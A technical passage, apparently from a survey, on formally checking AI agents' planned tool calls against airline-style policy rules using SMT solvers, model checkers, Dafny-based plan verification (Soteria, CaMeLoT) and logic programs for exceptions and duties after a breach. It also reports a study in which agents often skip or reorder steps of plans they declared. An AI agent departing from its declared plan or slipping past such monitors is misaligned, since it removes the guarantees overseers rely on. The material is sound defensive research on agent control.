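A solver is sound if its `sat` and `unsat` answers are always correct, and complete for a class of formulas if it can always reach one of those answers. Soundness does not guarantee that the facts encoded in the formulas are true. cvc5 can output a proof of an `unsat` answer that a separate program can check, which protects against bugs in the solver.

No solver is complete for every formula, so a solver can also return a third answer, `unknown`, when its search is inconclusive. It may have run out of time or memory, or its methods may be unable to settle that kind of formula. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains language models to reason with Z3, lists an error message as another possible outcome, for instance when Z3 can't parse the input. Neither outcome is evidence that a call complies. The software should therefore allow a call only on the answer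 that means "permitted", which is `sat` if the query checks whether the rules can be satisfied and `unsat` if it checks whether the call can break one. Software that blocks only on the answer that means "forbidden" would let a call through whenever the solver crashed. After an `unknown`, a solver may still return values for the variables, but SMT-LIB doesn't require those values to satisfy the formulas.

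Under a time limit, the same call can pass on an idle machine and time out on a busy one. Z3's *Release Notes* describe a resource limit that avoids this inconsistency. AWS's checks return TOO_COMPLEX when an input exceeds their capacity. AWS recommends splitting the input or the policy and avoiding exponents and irrational numbers.

Most airline norms are easy for a solver. R1 compares a number with a constant, and if the developer stores times instead of ages, R1 becomes `now − booked_at ≤ 24`. Conditions like this, which limit the difference between two quantities, form a simple fragment of arithmetic for which Z3 has specialized methods. Z3 can usually handle sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers too, such as $100 per passenger.

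A norm that limits `rate × amount` is much harder to check when neither value is known, because the formula is then nonlinear. No procedure can decide every such formula over whole numbers, and Microsoft warns that Z3 may return `unknown` or run forever. Z3 still solves many individual cases. If the software fills in either value first, the formula becomes linear and the difficulty disappears, which is another reason to look up missing facts before calling the solver.

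Two formulas with the same meaning can also take a solver very different amounts of work. *Schwarz* (2026), a system in which language models help verify programs, advises the model, for example, to introduce a running total when a proof concerns the total of a list, instead of asking the solver to reason about the whole sum. It also advises using mathematical integers for most arithmetic and bit-vectors, which represent numbers as a computer stores them, only when overflow or the exact bits matter. Z3 translates each bit of a bit-vector into a true-or-false variable, and Bjørner and Nachmanson report that the 256-bit numbers in smart contracts strain this method.

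Formulas that begin with "for every" are another common cause of `unknown`. R2 and R3 have this form, since they apply to every cancellation in the trace. For a finished trace, the software can avoid this by writing out the condition once for each call. A program that can loop has no fixed number of calls, so *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) sets a maximum length and has the solver look for violations in runs up to that length. If the limit is 20 steps, the solver can't find a violation that first occurs at step 21.

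## Testing a sequence of steps with a model checker

R2 and R3 concern the order of actions, so they suit a model checker, which tests every run that a plan could produce. A person or a program first has to translate the plan into a graph of states and transitions, and the norm into a temporal-logic formula.

### From prose to a graph

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, have a language model do both translations. To build the graph, the language model creates a true-or-false variable for each fact in the description and sets the starting values. It then writes each action as a rule for changing the variables, with the action's preconditions as a guard and its effects as the new values. Another variable, `stage`, steps through the actions in the plan's order. The result is a Kripke structure, which consists of states, one or more of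 which are starting states, transitions between states, and a label on each state listing what is true there.

Suppose an agent at the airline desk drafts this plan: "Look up the booking, work out its age, cancel it, check for flown legs, and send a confirmation." The booking is 20 hours old, so R1 allows the cancellation. In the input language of NuSMV, the model checker that Ramani and colleagues use, the plan and R2 could look like this:

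```
MODULE main
VAR stage : {start, lookup, age, cancel, check, confirm, end};
ASSIGN
  init(stage) := start;
  next(stage) := case
    stage = start  : lookup;
    stage = lookup : age;
    stage = age    : cancel;
    stage = cancel : check;
    stage = check  : confirm;
    TRUE           : end;
  esac;
LTLSPEC !((stage != check) U (stage = cancel))
```

Each state here is a position in the plan. The last line expresses R2. NuSMV has no symbol for W, the weak "until" from the earlier table, so the line rules out any run that reaches a cancellation without an earlier check.

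As Dantas and colleagues explain, the standard way to find a counterexample is to build an automaton for the negated formula, combine it with the graph, and search for a run that fits both.

### A five-step plan by hand

For a plan that ends, the automaton can be very simple. Every formula about finite traces has a smallest finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it, and *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) relies on this result. The automaton for R2 covers a single booking and has three states. In it, "check" means a check that finds no flown legs.

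| Current state | After a check | After a cancellation | After anything else | Trace may end here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked (start) | Checked | Broken | Unchecked | Yes |
| Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Yes |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | No |

The plan takes the automaton through these states:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the booking | Unchecked |
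| 2 | Compute its age | Unchecked |
| 3 | Cancel | **Broken** |
| 4 | Check for flown legs | Broken |
| 5 | Send a confirmation | Broken |

The counterexample is *look up, compute age, cancel*. The check at step 4 comes too late, even though it finds nothing wrong.

Swapping steps 3 and 4 moves the automaton to *checked* before the cancellation, so the plan passes, but only because "check" is assumed to return a clean result. If the check finds a flown leg, the automaton stays in *unchecked* and the cancellation breaks R2. A fixed sequence goes on to the cancellation regardless of the result, so the agent needs a plan with a branch, which the next section covers.

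In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) wrote an eight-step plan for dealing with a compromised computer, then made seven faulty variants to test a model checker. One variant isolated the computer before confirming that it was the right one, and another opened an incident ticket but never resolved it. The model checker caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL, a defence that tests each call as it runs, caught one. The researchers deliberately chose norms that CaMeL can't naturally express, so the result shows what model checking can detect, but not how often agents make such mistakes.

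Their system also keeps a history flag for each tool, which becomes true when the plan calls the tool and stays true. With such a flag, R2 becomes "whenever the agent cancels, the check flag is true", and the formula no longer has to refer to earlier steps. A norm written for a flag can fail if the variable marks an event instead. For example, a cooking rule in another system, VeriPlan, has the form G (¬brown U mix), which means that at every moment, no browning happens from then on until "mix" is true. This works if "mix" stays true once the cook has mixed the ingredients. If "mix" is true only during the mixing step, the formula rejects even the correct order, because it requires "mix" to be true during the browning step.

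### Where the plan ends

Temporal logic was designed for systems that run indefinitely, such as operating systems, and NuSMV still works with infinite runs. This causes a problem for R3. Without its last step, the plan above would cancel without confirming. But if we read it as the start of an infinite run, it hasn't broken R3 yet, because a confirmation could still follow.

*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, sets out the finite-trace version of the logic. It keeps the same operators but applies them only to the steps in the trace, so "eventually" means "at some point up to and including the last step". The automaton for R3 needs only two states, *settled* and *owed*. A cancellation moves it to *owed*, a confirmation moves it back to *settled*, and the trace may end only in *settled*. The shortened plan ends in *owed*, so the checker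 rejects it.

A runtime monitor can reach this verdict only when the task ends. Until then it has only a prefix of the trace. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) distinguishes such a prefix from a completed trace.

A set of norms can be possible to follow under one reading and impossible under the other. Suppose the agent must send at least one message, every message from the agent must be followed by one from the customer and vice versa, and the two must never write at the same time. An endless conversation can satisfy these norms, but one that ends can't, because nobody answers the last message. The formula for this example comes from *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014).

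They also examine the usual workaround, which is to add an end marker that stays true forever while everything else becomes false. The `end` stage in the NuSMV file does this. Repeating the final action instead would make the agent appear to send confirmations forever. The workaround gives the same answer as the finite reading for 17 of 18 common patterns in Declare, a language for describing business processes, including the patterns behind R2 and R3. The exception is the pattern that prohibits one action from directly following another. On a finite trace, its standard formula also prohibits the first of the two actions from coming last, because the formula requires a next step.

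### Can a language model write the graph?

In October 2025, Ramani and colleagues tested their method on a simplified version of PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems. Each problem describes a situation, a goal and a plan in prose, and the task is to decide whether the plan is valid. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each received one worked example, then wrote a NuSMV model for each problem and a formula, F(goal), meaning that the plan eventually reaches the goal. NuSMV then checked the model against the formula to determine whether the plan was valid. For comparison, both language models also judged the plans directly.

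| Method | No verdict | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 alone | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

F1 combines precision, the share of accepted plans that were valid, with recall, the share of valid plans that were accepted. For GPT-5 with NuSMV, precision was 99.4% and recall was 93.3%, so most of the errors were valid plans that were rejected. Accuracy and F1 exclude cases where NuSMV gave no verdict because it couldn't parse the language model's output. If those cases count as failures, GPT-5 with NuSMV was right about 89% of the time.

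The model checker therefore made GPT-5 less accurate, and the process took about three times as long. Ramani and colleagues still favour formal checking because a direct judgement carries no guarantee. But their guarantee covers only the generated graph and formula, and the study did not establish whether these matched the prose. Some of the models GPT-5 generated passed verification without fully reflecting the plan. Even a correct verdict is weak evidence that the graph is faithful, because GPT-5 can usually judge a plan's validity directly and might write a graph to match that judgement. The study also tested whether plans reach their goals rather than whether they comply with norms.

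An agent can avoid the problem by writing its plan as code. In *CaMeLoT*, plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and an ordinary parser extracts the graph. Code can also generate the formulas. When Nikolaou and colleagues asked language models to write temporal-logic formulas directly, every formula for a task was usable in 12 of 97 tasks with GPT-4.1 nano and in 96 with Claude Haiku 4.5. "Usable" here means only that the syntax was valid and the names existed. In Nikolaou and colleagues' own system, the model chooses from ten types of requirement and fills in the tool names, and a program writes the formula. All the resulting formulas were usable, and in 85 of the 97 tasks the state-changing actions that the system treated as required exactly matched the known solution.

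### VeriPlan and its users

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), a system that helps people plan everyday tasks, has the user check the translation of the rules. In one test scenario, a family counsellor has to escort three relatives from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time, without leaving either of two quarrelling pairs alone together.

GPT-4 drafts a plan, and a rule translator extracts the rules from the user's request. The translator sorts each rule into one of six categories, such as sequential order or fixed times, and fills in a formula template. It then translates the formula back into plain language for the user to confirm or reject. This check catches some errors but can miss others. For example, the formula for a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 p.m. uses "eventually", which would also allow a party on Thursday. If the plain-language version repeats the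 original sentence, the user won't be able to see the error.

Each rule also has a slider for its strictness. Breaking a hard rule makes a plan invalid, while breaking a soft rule only produces a warning. The system randomly chooses which rules to check, choosing softer ones less often, so it may report a broken soft rule in one check and miss it in the next. Sliders suit preferences, such as when to play tennis, better than norms like R1. In the hospital scenario, one participant gave the rule against relatives moving around unescorted a strictness of 70%, even though it was a safety protocol.

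Once the rules are set, a language model translates the plan for PRISM, a model checker that can also handle probabilities. The system sends PRISM's findings to the user and to GPT-4. GPT-4 has three attempts in total before the system asks the user to adjust the rules.

Twelve people tried the full system and three reduced versions. They rated the full system significantly higher than GPT-4 alone for perceived performance, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. Removing the sliders significantly lowered only the usefulness rating. When participants couldn't correct the rules, five gave up after at most two attempts because the rules were wrong. This suggests that users valued the checker only when it tested plans against the right rules. The study measured opinions and didn't report how many plans broke a rule.

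### How the number of states grows

The counsellor's problem has only 2⁴ = 16 arrangements, because each of the four people can be in either of two rooms. Six of these arrangements leave a quarrelling pair alone. Each extra person doubles the total, so 20 people would have 1,048,576 arrangements.

At the airline desk, the length of a plan adds fewer cases to check than the facts that are unknown when the checker runs. The five-step plan above has only seven states, including the start and end. If the checker has to cover every possible booking, however, a leg may or may not have been flown, the airline may or may not have cancelled, and the booking's age could be any of the 8,760 hours in a year. That makes 2 × 2 × 8,760 = 35,040 cases for one booking and about 1.2 billion for two.

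Abstraction reduces this number by removing details that the norms don't use. R1 depends only on whether the booking is more than 24 hours old, so a yes-or-no variable can replace the exact age. Each booking then has eight cases, and ten bookings have 8¹⁰, or about 1.1 billion, combinations. R1 to R3 each apply to one booking at a time, so the checker can examine the bookings separately, which leaves only 80 cases. It couldn't do this if a norm allowed each customer only one free cancellation.

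Removing too much detail, such as the booking numbers that R2 compares, can hide a violation. Abstraction can also cause false alarms. In an example from *CaMeLoT*, a plan reads a chat channel, has a language model extract Bob's email address, and sends Bob a message. The graph records that the address came from an untrusted source but not the address itself, so the checker rejects the plan even if the address is correct. Nikolaou and colleagues accept such false alarms because they often require only one round of replanning.

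Dantas and colleagues state that the computation needed for a check grows in proportion to the size of the graph but exponentially with the length of the formula. Keeping norms separate therefore helps. If each of the 24 airline formulas had a three-state automaton, checking them one by one would involve 72 states in total, while a single combined automaton could have up to 3²⁴, or about 282 billion.

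Instead of listing states one by one, NuSMV can also have a solver search for violations up to a maximum length, as in the bounded search described earlier. If a plan has a fixed number of steps, a search that covers all of them misses no violations. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes that deciding whether any finite trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete, but NP-complete if the trace's length is limited. NP-complete problems are still hard in the worst case but are generally thought to be easier than PSPACE-complete ones.

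Long plans remain difficult to check when each step can have several outcomes. Thirty steps with two possible results each can produce 2³⁰ runs, again about a billion. A survey by Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. No study in the survey had used model checking on realistic tasks with hundreds of actions.

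## Testing a plan with branches before any tool is called

When a customer asks to cancel, the agent can't tell which action is right until it looks up the booking. Under the policy that Barres and colleagues use, the agent must transfer the customer to a human if the customer has flown any part of the trip, cancel if the trip qualifies on one of four grounds, and otherwise refuse. If the agent plans with a fixed list of steps, it has to choose one of these outcomes before the first lookup. It could draft a new list after each lookup, but each test would then cover only the next few steps, so no test would show in advance that a confirmation follows every cancellation.

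A plan with branches covers every outcome, so a verifier can test the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, is built around such plans. It uses the program verifier Dafny, which can reason about both the order of calls and values such as ages and prices.

### Plans as guarded transitions

Soteria represents a plan as a guarded transition system, a graph in which each state is a stage of the procedure and each transition makes at most one call before moving to the next state. A guard is a condition on the data collected so far, such as `hours ≤ 24`, and a run can take a transition only if its guard is true. Variables carry results from one state to later ones. A run ends either in an accepting state, where the agent has completed the task, or in a halting state, where it can't safely continue.

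The language model writes the plan in a small language that resembles Python. The main example in the paper is a faulty plan for cancelling a reservation. Here it is in simpler notation, with a confirmation step added for R3:

```
LOOKUP:    booking = get_booking(id)     → AGE
AGE:       hours = booking_age(id)       → DECIDE
DECIDE:    if hours ≤ 24                 → CANCEL
           otherwise                     → REFUSE
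CANCEL:    cancel(id)                    → CONFIRM
CONFIRM:   confirm(id)                   → DONE

DONE:      accepting
REFUSE:    halting
```

The plan never checks whether the airline cancelled the flight, so an agent following it would refuse some customers whom R1 allows to cancel. This is unhelpful but breaks no norm. The plan's fault is that it omits the check for flown legs that R2 requires.

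Some steps need judgement, such as choosing among the flights that a search returned. For these, a plan can hand the choice back to the language model and attach a condition that the answer must meet, for instance that every chosen flight has enough seats. The verifier assumes that the answer meets this condition, and the software checks that it does when the plan runs.

### Facts carried from state to state

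For each state in the plan, Soteria computes a symbolic state, a formula that describes every combination of values with which a run could arrive there. The computation starts from the plan's precondition, here that `id` is a valid booking number. Each transition then adds its guard and the effect of its action:

```
facts at next state  =  facts at current state  ∧  guard  ∧  effect of action
```

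For an assignment such as `fee = 20`, the effect is that equation. For a tool call, it is whatever the tool's contract guarantees about the result. In the cancellation plan, the facts build up as follows:

| State | Added on the way there |
|---|---|
| LOOKUP | `id` is a valid booking number |
| AGE | `booking` is the record for `id` |
| DECIDE | `hours` is the age of that booking |
| CANCEL | `hours ≤ 24` |
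| REFUSE | `hours > 24` |

The formula `hours ≤ 24` covers every recent booking, so the verifier doesn't have to check each of the 8,760 possible ages from the earlier example.

When several transitions lead to the same state, Soteria joins their formulas with "or". A longer version of the plan also lets business-class passengers cancel, which gives CANCEL two incoming transitions:

```
facts at CANCEL  =  (... ∧ hours ≤ 24)  ∨  (... ∧ hours > 24 ∧ cabin = "business")
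```

After this point, the proof can't assume that the booking is recent. If a later step needed a recent booking, the plan would have to check its age again.

### Contracts and dead ends

Soteria tests whether every call meets its tool's contract, whether the plan never gets stuck, and whether every path satisfies every norm. Dafny uses Z3 to try to prove these properties for all possible values of the variables. According to Microsoft's *Dafny* page, programmers use the verifier much like a type checker, changing the program whenever it reports an error. In Soteria, the language model makes the changes.

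The contract test checks that the facts at a state and the guard on the transition together imply the tool's precondition. Suppose a refund tool requires a positive amount and the plan passes it `price − fee`. If nothing in the plan rules out a fee larger than the price, the test fails. Adding the guard `price > fee` before the call fixes this, provided the plan also has a branch for when the guard is false.

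A call can meet a tool's contract and still violate a norm, so the norms need a separate test. A precondition restricts only the inputs of one call. According to the airline policy in τ²-bench, for example, the cancellation tool doesn't check whether a booking qualifies for cancellation.

The progress test checks for states where a run would get stuck. At each state with guards, the known facts must imply that at least one guard is true. If DECIDE had the guards `hours < 24` and `hours > 24`, a booking exactly 24 hours old would satisfy neither, and the agent would have no next step. The plan above passes because "otherwise" covers every remaining case.

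The test also requires each non-final state to be reachable in some run. An unreachable state may be a useless branch, but it can also result from a faulty contract. If a tool's contract guaranteed something impossible, the facts after that call would contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so every later contract and norm would appear to hold. Because the test leaves out final states, it would miss an impossible guarantee on the last call before the end.

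A norm can also block all progress, whatever the plan. *NOMOS* describes a retail clause that requires the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. The first formalization blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the only two tools that could do the authentication. *NOMOS* finds such deadlocks by testing whether a rule blocks the tools that could satisfy it. This test needs no plan and takes milliseconds. Soteria's progress test would miss the problem because it examines the guards in a plan, not the norms. Every plan that called a tool would fail the policy test instead.

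### A record of calls for the policy test

R2 and R3 concern the order of calls, which the facts in a symbolic state don't include. Soteria therefore adds a step counter, a log of calls for each tool that a norm mentions, and a map of where each variable's value came from. These records are "ghost" variables, which Dafny uses during verification but leaves out of the running program.

Each action raises the counter by one, and each log entry stores the counter, the inputs and the result. On the path to DONE, the faulty plan produces these entries, shown here as one table:

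| Step | Tool | Booking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `get_booking` | `id` | `booking` |
| 1 | `booking_age` | `id` | `hours` |
| 2 | `cancel` | `id` | cancelled |
| 3 | `confirm` | `id` | sent |

The entries contain variables such as `hours` instead of particular numbers because the proof has to cover every customer. The symbolic state limits the values of those variables. For example, the evidence-based version of R1 requires an earlier call that returned an age of at most 24 hours. The log contains that call, and the guard before CANCEL ensures that its result was at most 24.

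With these records, "came before" becomes a comparison of step numbers, and R2 becomes a statement about two logs:

```
for every entry c in the cancel log
  there is an entry d in the check_flown log with
    d.step < c.step   and   d.id = c.id   and   d.result = "none flown"
```

Dafny has to prove each norm at every final state, whether accepting or halting, so R3 also applies to a plan that cancels and then halts. Checking only the final states is enough for completed runs. Soteria allows no loops, so a plan that passes the progress test always reaches a final state, and the step numbers still show any earlier mistake in the order. The proof of R3 doesn't cover a run that stops early, for instance because the customer closes the chat between the cancellation and the confirmation.

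Soteria uses the map of value origins to check the value-flow rules described earlier, such as the rule that a refund must derive from a booking the agent looked up. It checks the origins at the point where the plan makes the call. If a plan refunds an amount taken from the booking and later resets that variable to zero, the refund still passes. If one branch replaces the amount with a fixed 50 before the refund, the whole plan fails, even if every other branch is correct.

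### The rejected plan and its repair

The faulty plan passes the contract and progress tests. At REFUSE it also satisfies every norm, because the empty cancel log leaves nothing to test. At DONE, R3 holds because the confirmation at step 3 follows the cancellation at step 2, but R2 fails because the cancel log has an entry and the `check_flown` log has none. Dafny reports an error for R2, and Soteria rejects the plan before any tool runs.

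Adding a call to `check_flown` after LOOKUP isn't enough, because the tool's contract allows either answer. To pass, the plan has to branch on the result:

```
LOOKUP:    booking = get_booking(id)     → CHECK
CHECK:     legs = check_flown(id)        → FLOWN
FLOWN:     if legs = "none flown"        → AGE
           otherwise                     → REFUSE
AGE:       hours = booking_age(id)       → DECIDE
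DECIDE:    if hours ≤ 24                 → CANCEL
           otherwise                     → REFUSE
CANCEL:    cancel(id)                    → CONFIRM
CONFIRM:   confirm(id)                   → DONE

DONE:      accepting
REFUSE:    halting
```

Every run that reaches CANCEL now logs a clean check for the same booking number at a lower step number. Dafny can prove R2 at both final states without information on whether this customer has flown. He and colleagues also put the check between the lookup and the age calculation. Checking just before the cancellation would also pass, and would save a call when the booking is too old anyway. Under the real airline policy, the branch for flown legs would transfer the customer to a human instead of refusing.

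### Sub-plans that work like tools

A request to cancel one trip, refund it and book another involves three procedures, and a single plan for all of them would be long and easy to get wrong. Soteria therefore has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures, which a language model helps to write during setup. Each sub-plan has its own contract. For example, the cancellation sub-plan requires a valid reservation number and guarantees that the reservation is either cancelled or, if the policy doesn't permit that, left unchanged.

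A larger plan can call a verified sub-plan as if it were a tool, and must specify what happens if the sub-plan completes the request and what happens if it halts. When Soteria verifies the larger plan, it checks that the sub-plan's precondition holds and then assumes its guarantee, without checking its steps again. In airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini, sub-plans reduced the median plan size from 11 states to 8, and 65 of 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 without sub-plans.

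This separation can hide violations that span several sub-plans. Suppose a norm allows each customer only one free cancellation, and a plan invokes the cancellation sub-plan twice. Each invocation complies on its own, and the larger plan's proof doesn't cover the calls inside the sub-plan. The builder would have to add the number of cancellations to the sub-plan's contract or leave this norm to the runtime monitor.

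### Plans with loops

Soteria rejects any plan with a loop, because it computes each state's facts from earlier states, and in a loop a state would come before itself. A plan therefore can't include an instruction to keep searching until the agent finds a suitable flight. In a conversation, the agent gets around this partly by drafting a new plan each time the customer replies.

*CaMeLoT*, the model-checking system by Nikolaou and colleagues described in the previous section, does allow loops. Its graph can repeat or leave a loop after each pass, so the check covers any number of repetitions. Some of these runs may be impossible in the real program, which is another source of false alarms. Of 28 security policies from an earlier system, *CaMeLoT* could test 22 before execution. The other six depended on facts available only at runtime, such as who can currently read a shared file.

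### What the proof assumes

Soteria's proof relies on the tool contracts, and even an accurate contract can be too weak. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Meijer gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The agent's plan deletes `*.txt`, every text file. The plan passes if the tool's contract guarantees only that matching files are deleted and the goal requires only that those two files are gone. Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, which states what must stay unchanged. The tool's contract should guarantee that files not matching the pattern remain. The goal needs a frame condition too, because deleting every text file would otherwise still achieve it.

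The steps that a language model performs need a similar assumption. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) uses the proof language Lean to verify agent workflows with branches, loops and reusable parts. It assumes that if a step's precondition holds, the language model can produce a result that meets the step's postcondition. Under that assumption, the verification can find a step that needs a data field no earlier step provides. It can't predict whether the model will perform a step badly, so *Lean4Agent* also examines the trace afterwards.

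The proof also assumes that the agent follows the plan, and agents often don't when nothing enforces it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans and then carry them out on four benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, the agents completed every declared step in order in 12% to 68% of runs, even with extra actions allowed in between. They were less likely to follow longer plans. On a web-browsing benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 39% of its plans with four or five steps but only 6% of those with more than ten. Deviating from a plan doesn't necessarily violate a norm, but skipping the flown-legs check before a cancellation would.

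Agents follow a plan somewhat more closely when they are reminded of it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs by coding agents and found that repeating the plan every five steps reduced deviations. Soteria similarly gives the agent a flowchart of the remaining steps and shortens it as results come in. The agent can still choose a call that departs from the plan, so the guarantee for the actual run depends on the runtime monitor.

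## Using logic programs for exceptions and for duties that follow a breach

A monitor can still let a bad call through if its facts are wrong. Suppose the airline customer claims they booked 20 hours ago, the checker receives that figure, and the agent cancels the booking. A later lookup shows that the booking was 26 hours old and the airline is still operating the flight. The agent has broken R1, so R4 requires it to reinstate the booking and tell a supervisor.

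A checker that treats R1 as a hard "never" over the whole trace can't guide the agent from here. The wrongful cancellation stays in the trace whatever happens next, so every continuation breaks R1:

| What the agent does next | R1 over the whole trace | R4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstates the booking and tells a supervisor | Broken | Met |
| Reinstates the booking and tells nobody | Broken | Broken |
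| Ends the conversation | Broken | Broken |

If the software allows a call only while some continuation could still satisfy every norm, it blocks every call after the breach, including the reinstatement. A guard that applies R1 only to cancellation calls, like He and colleagues' monitor, would allow the reinstatement, but it would also let the agent end the conversation without reinstating anything.

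The builder could write R4 as a separate formula: if the agent cancels a booking that is more than 24 hours old and whose flight the airline did not cancel, it must reinstate the booking and tell a supervisor before the conversation ends. This works but copies R1's condition into R4. If the airline later lets business-class passengers cancel at any time and someone updates only R1, R4 will still require the agent to reinstate a business-class booking that it was allowed to cancel. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, warns that people can make mistakes when they translate such interacting norms into temporal logic by hand, and considers that logic better suited to straightforward safety constraints.

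### Breaches as conclusions

Answer set programming avoids the copying because one rule can use another rule's conclusion. In the program below, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and B stands for any booking. `cancelled` means the agent cancelled the booking, and `age` is the booking's age at cancellation, or its current age if the agent hasn't cancelled it.

```
forbidden(B)       :- booking(B), not exception(B).
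exception(B)       :- age(B, H), H <= 24.
exception(B)       :- airline_cancelled(B).

breach(B)          :- cancelled(B), forbidden(B).
must_reinstate(B)  :- breach(B), not reinstated(B).
must_report(B)     :- breach(B), not supervisor_told(B).
```

The first three lines are R1 and its exceptions, and the last three are R4. A solver computes the program's answer sets, which are the sets of conclusions that the facts and rules jointly support. This program has exactly one answer set for any set of facts:

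| Facts about the booking | Does R1 forbid cancelling? | Breach? | Open duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 hours old | Yes | No | None |
| 26 hours old, agent cancelled it | Yes | Yes | Reinstate, tell a supervisor |
| The same, then agent reinstated it | Yes | Yes | Tell a supervisor |
| 26 hours old, agent cancelled it, airline had cancelled the flight | No | No | None |

In the last row, an extra fact removes the breach and both duties. A new fact can never remove a conclusion in classical logic, but it can with default negation (`not`). The business-class change now takes one line, `exception(B) :- business(B)`, and R4 needs no edit.

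Answer set programs can also contain constraints, which are rules with nothing before the `:-`. A constraint rejects any answer set in which all its conditions hold. If the builder wrote R1 as the constraint `:- cancelled(B), forbidden(B)`, the second row would have no answer set, and the program could no longer derive the duties. To check a plan, the builder can instead add the planned actions as facts and reject plans that cause a new breach or leave a duty open at the end.

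Under default negation, the program assumes that the airline did not cancel when there is no record that it did. This assumption is cautious before the agent cancels a booking. Afterwards, it can lead the program to report a false breach and require the agent to reinstate a booking that was cancelled correctly.

### Priorities and "failing that"

Defeasible deontic logic has obligation and permission built in, and it keeps priorities separate from the rules. Neufeld explains that a strict rule always applies, while a defeasible rule applies unless a conflicting rule defeats it. Neufeld's example is a traffic code that forbids proceeding at a red light but permits turning right if it is safe. Software can recognize the permission as an exception only if it also has a rule that turning right counts as proceeding.

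R1 and R4 could look like this:

```
N1   booking            ⇒O  ¬cancel ⊗ reinstate
N2   booking            ⇒O  ¬cancel ⊗ tell_supervisor
E1   recent             ⇒P  cancel
E2   airline_cancelled  ⇒P  cancel

E1 > N1,   E1 > N2,   E2 > N1,   E2 > N2
```

The arrow ⇒O introduces an obligation and ⇒P a permission, ⊗ means "failing that", and > means "overrides". For a 26-hour-old booking, the logic derives an obligation not to cancel. Once the facts include a cancellation, it derives obligations to reinstate the booking and tell a supervisor. If the booking is recent, E1 overrides both chains and neither obligation arises.

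R4 needs two chains because it requires an agent that cancels a booking both to reinstate it and to tell a supervisor. With the single chain `¬cancel ⊗ reinstate ⊗ tell_supervisor`, the agent would have to tell a supervisor only if it also failed to reinstate the booking. The priority E1 > N2 is needed so that the permission to cancel a recent booking overrides the chain about the supervisor.

Someone normally has to write these priorities, but Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, compute them from the scope and order of a person's instructions. Suppose Karli tells an agent "do not share my medical records" and later allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions. The narrower permission becomes an exception to the prohibition. If she had given the permission first, the broader prohibition would have cancelled it. Whichever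 comes first, a prohibition narrower than a permission becomes an exception to it, and a prohibition that only partly overlaps a permission takes precedence where they overlap.

Their dialogue agent, SocialBot, answered correctly in all 1,536 test conversations, which covered every type of conflict but only one action, sharing preferences. It uses a symbolic planner and no language model. An obligation only makes an action permissible and never prompts the agent to act, so the method couldn't enforce R4. Its ordering rule also suits one person's changing wishes better than an airline's policy. In an airline's policy, a new general ban would cancel every older exception it covers, even those the airline meant to keep.

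### Constraints that lapse and constraints with weights

Gupta and colleagues keep obligations as constraints but let a constraint lapse once someone has broken it. They test this on a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm introduced in 1963. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. Standard deontic logic derives both that he ought to tell them and that he ought not to. Their program has four lines:

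```
-go :- not go, not -go.     % he must go, unless he is known not to
:- go, not tell.            % if he goes, he must tell them
:- -go, not -tell.          % if he stays, he must not tell them
-go.                        % he stays
```

The last line makes `-go` a fact, so the first line has no further effect. The contradiction disappears, and the only acceptable outcome is that Jones stays at home and doesn't tell his neighbours he is coming.

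For checking plans, this is too permissive. If the last line is left out and Jones's choices are open, the program accepts both the outcome in which he goes and tells them and the outcome in which he does neither, without ranking the first as better. An airline desk built this way would accept a plan to cancel a booking wrongly, reinstate it and tell a supervisor as readily as a plan to refuse. The builder can prevent this by letting a constraint lapse only for a breach already in the trace, not one the plan would cause. A longer example from Gupta and colleagues comes closer to this, with a duty to return a borrowed car that lapses for a stated cause, such as the car being wrecked.

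Another option is to keep the broken norm in force and penalize the breach. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) represents obligations as weak constraints, which an answer set may violate. Each constraint has a weight and a level, and the solver searches for the answer sets with the lowest total weight of violations, giving priority to higher levels.

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) point out in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* that duties after a breach then need no special operator. Suppose R1 has weight 5 and R4 has weight 1. The penalty is 0 for refusing the customer, 5 for cancelling wrongly and then making amends, and 6 for cancelling wrongly without making amends. Any positive weights give the same order, so the agent should refuse if it still can and make amends if it can't.

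Exceptions are harder to express with weights. Engesser and Ciabattoni give a specific norm a higher weight than the general norm it conflicts with. But only obligations and prohibitions have weights in their system, and the exceptions to R1 are permissions, so the builder would still have to write those exceptions into R1's condition.

### Planning with penalties

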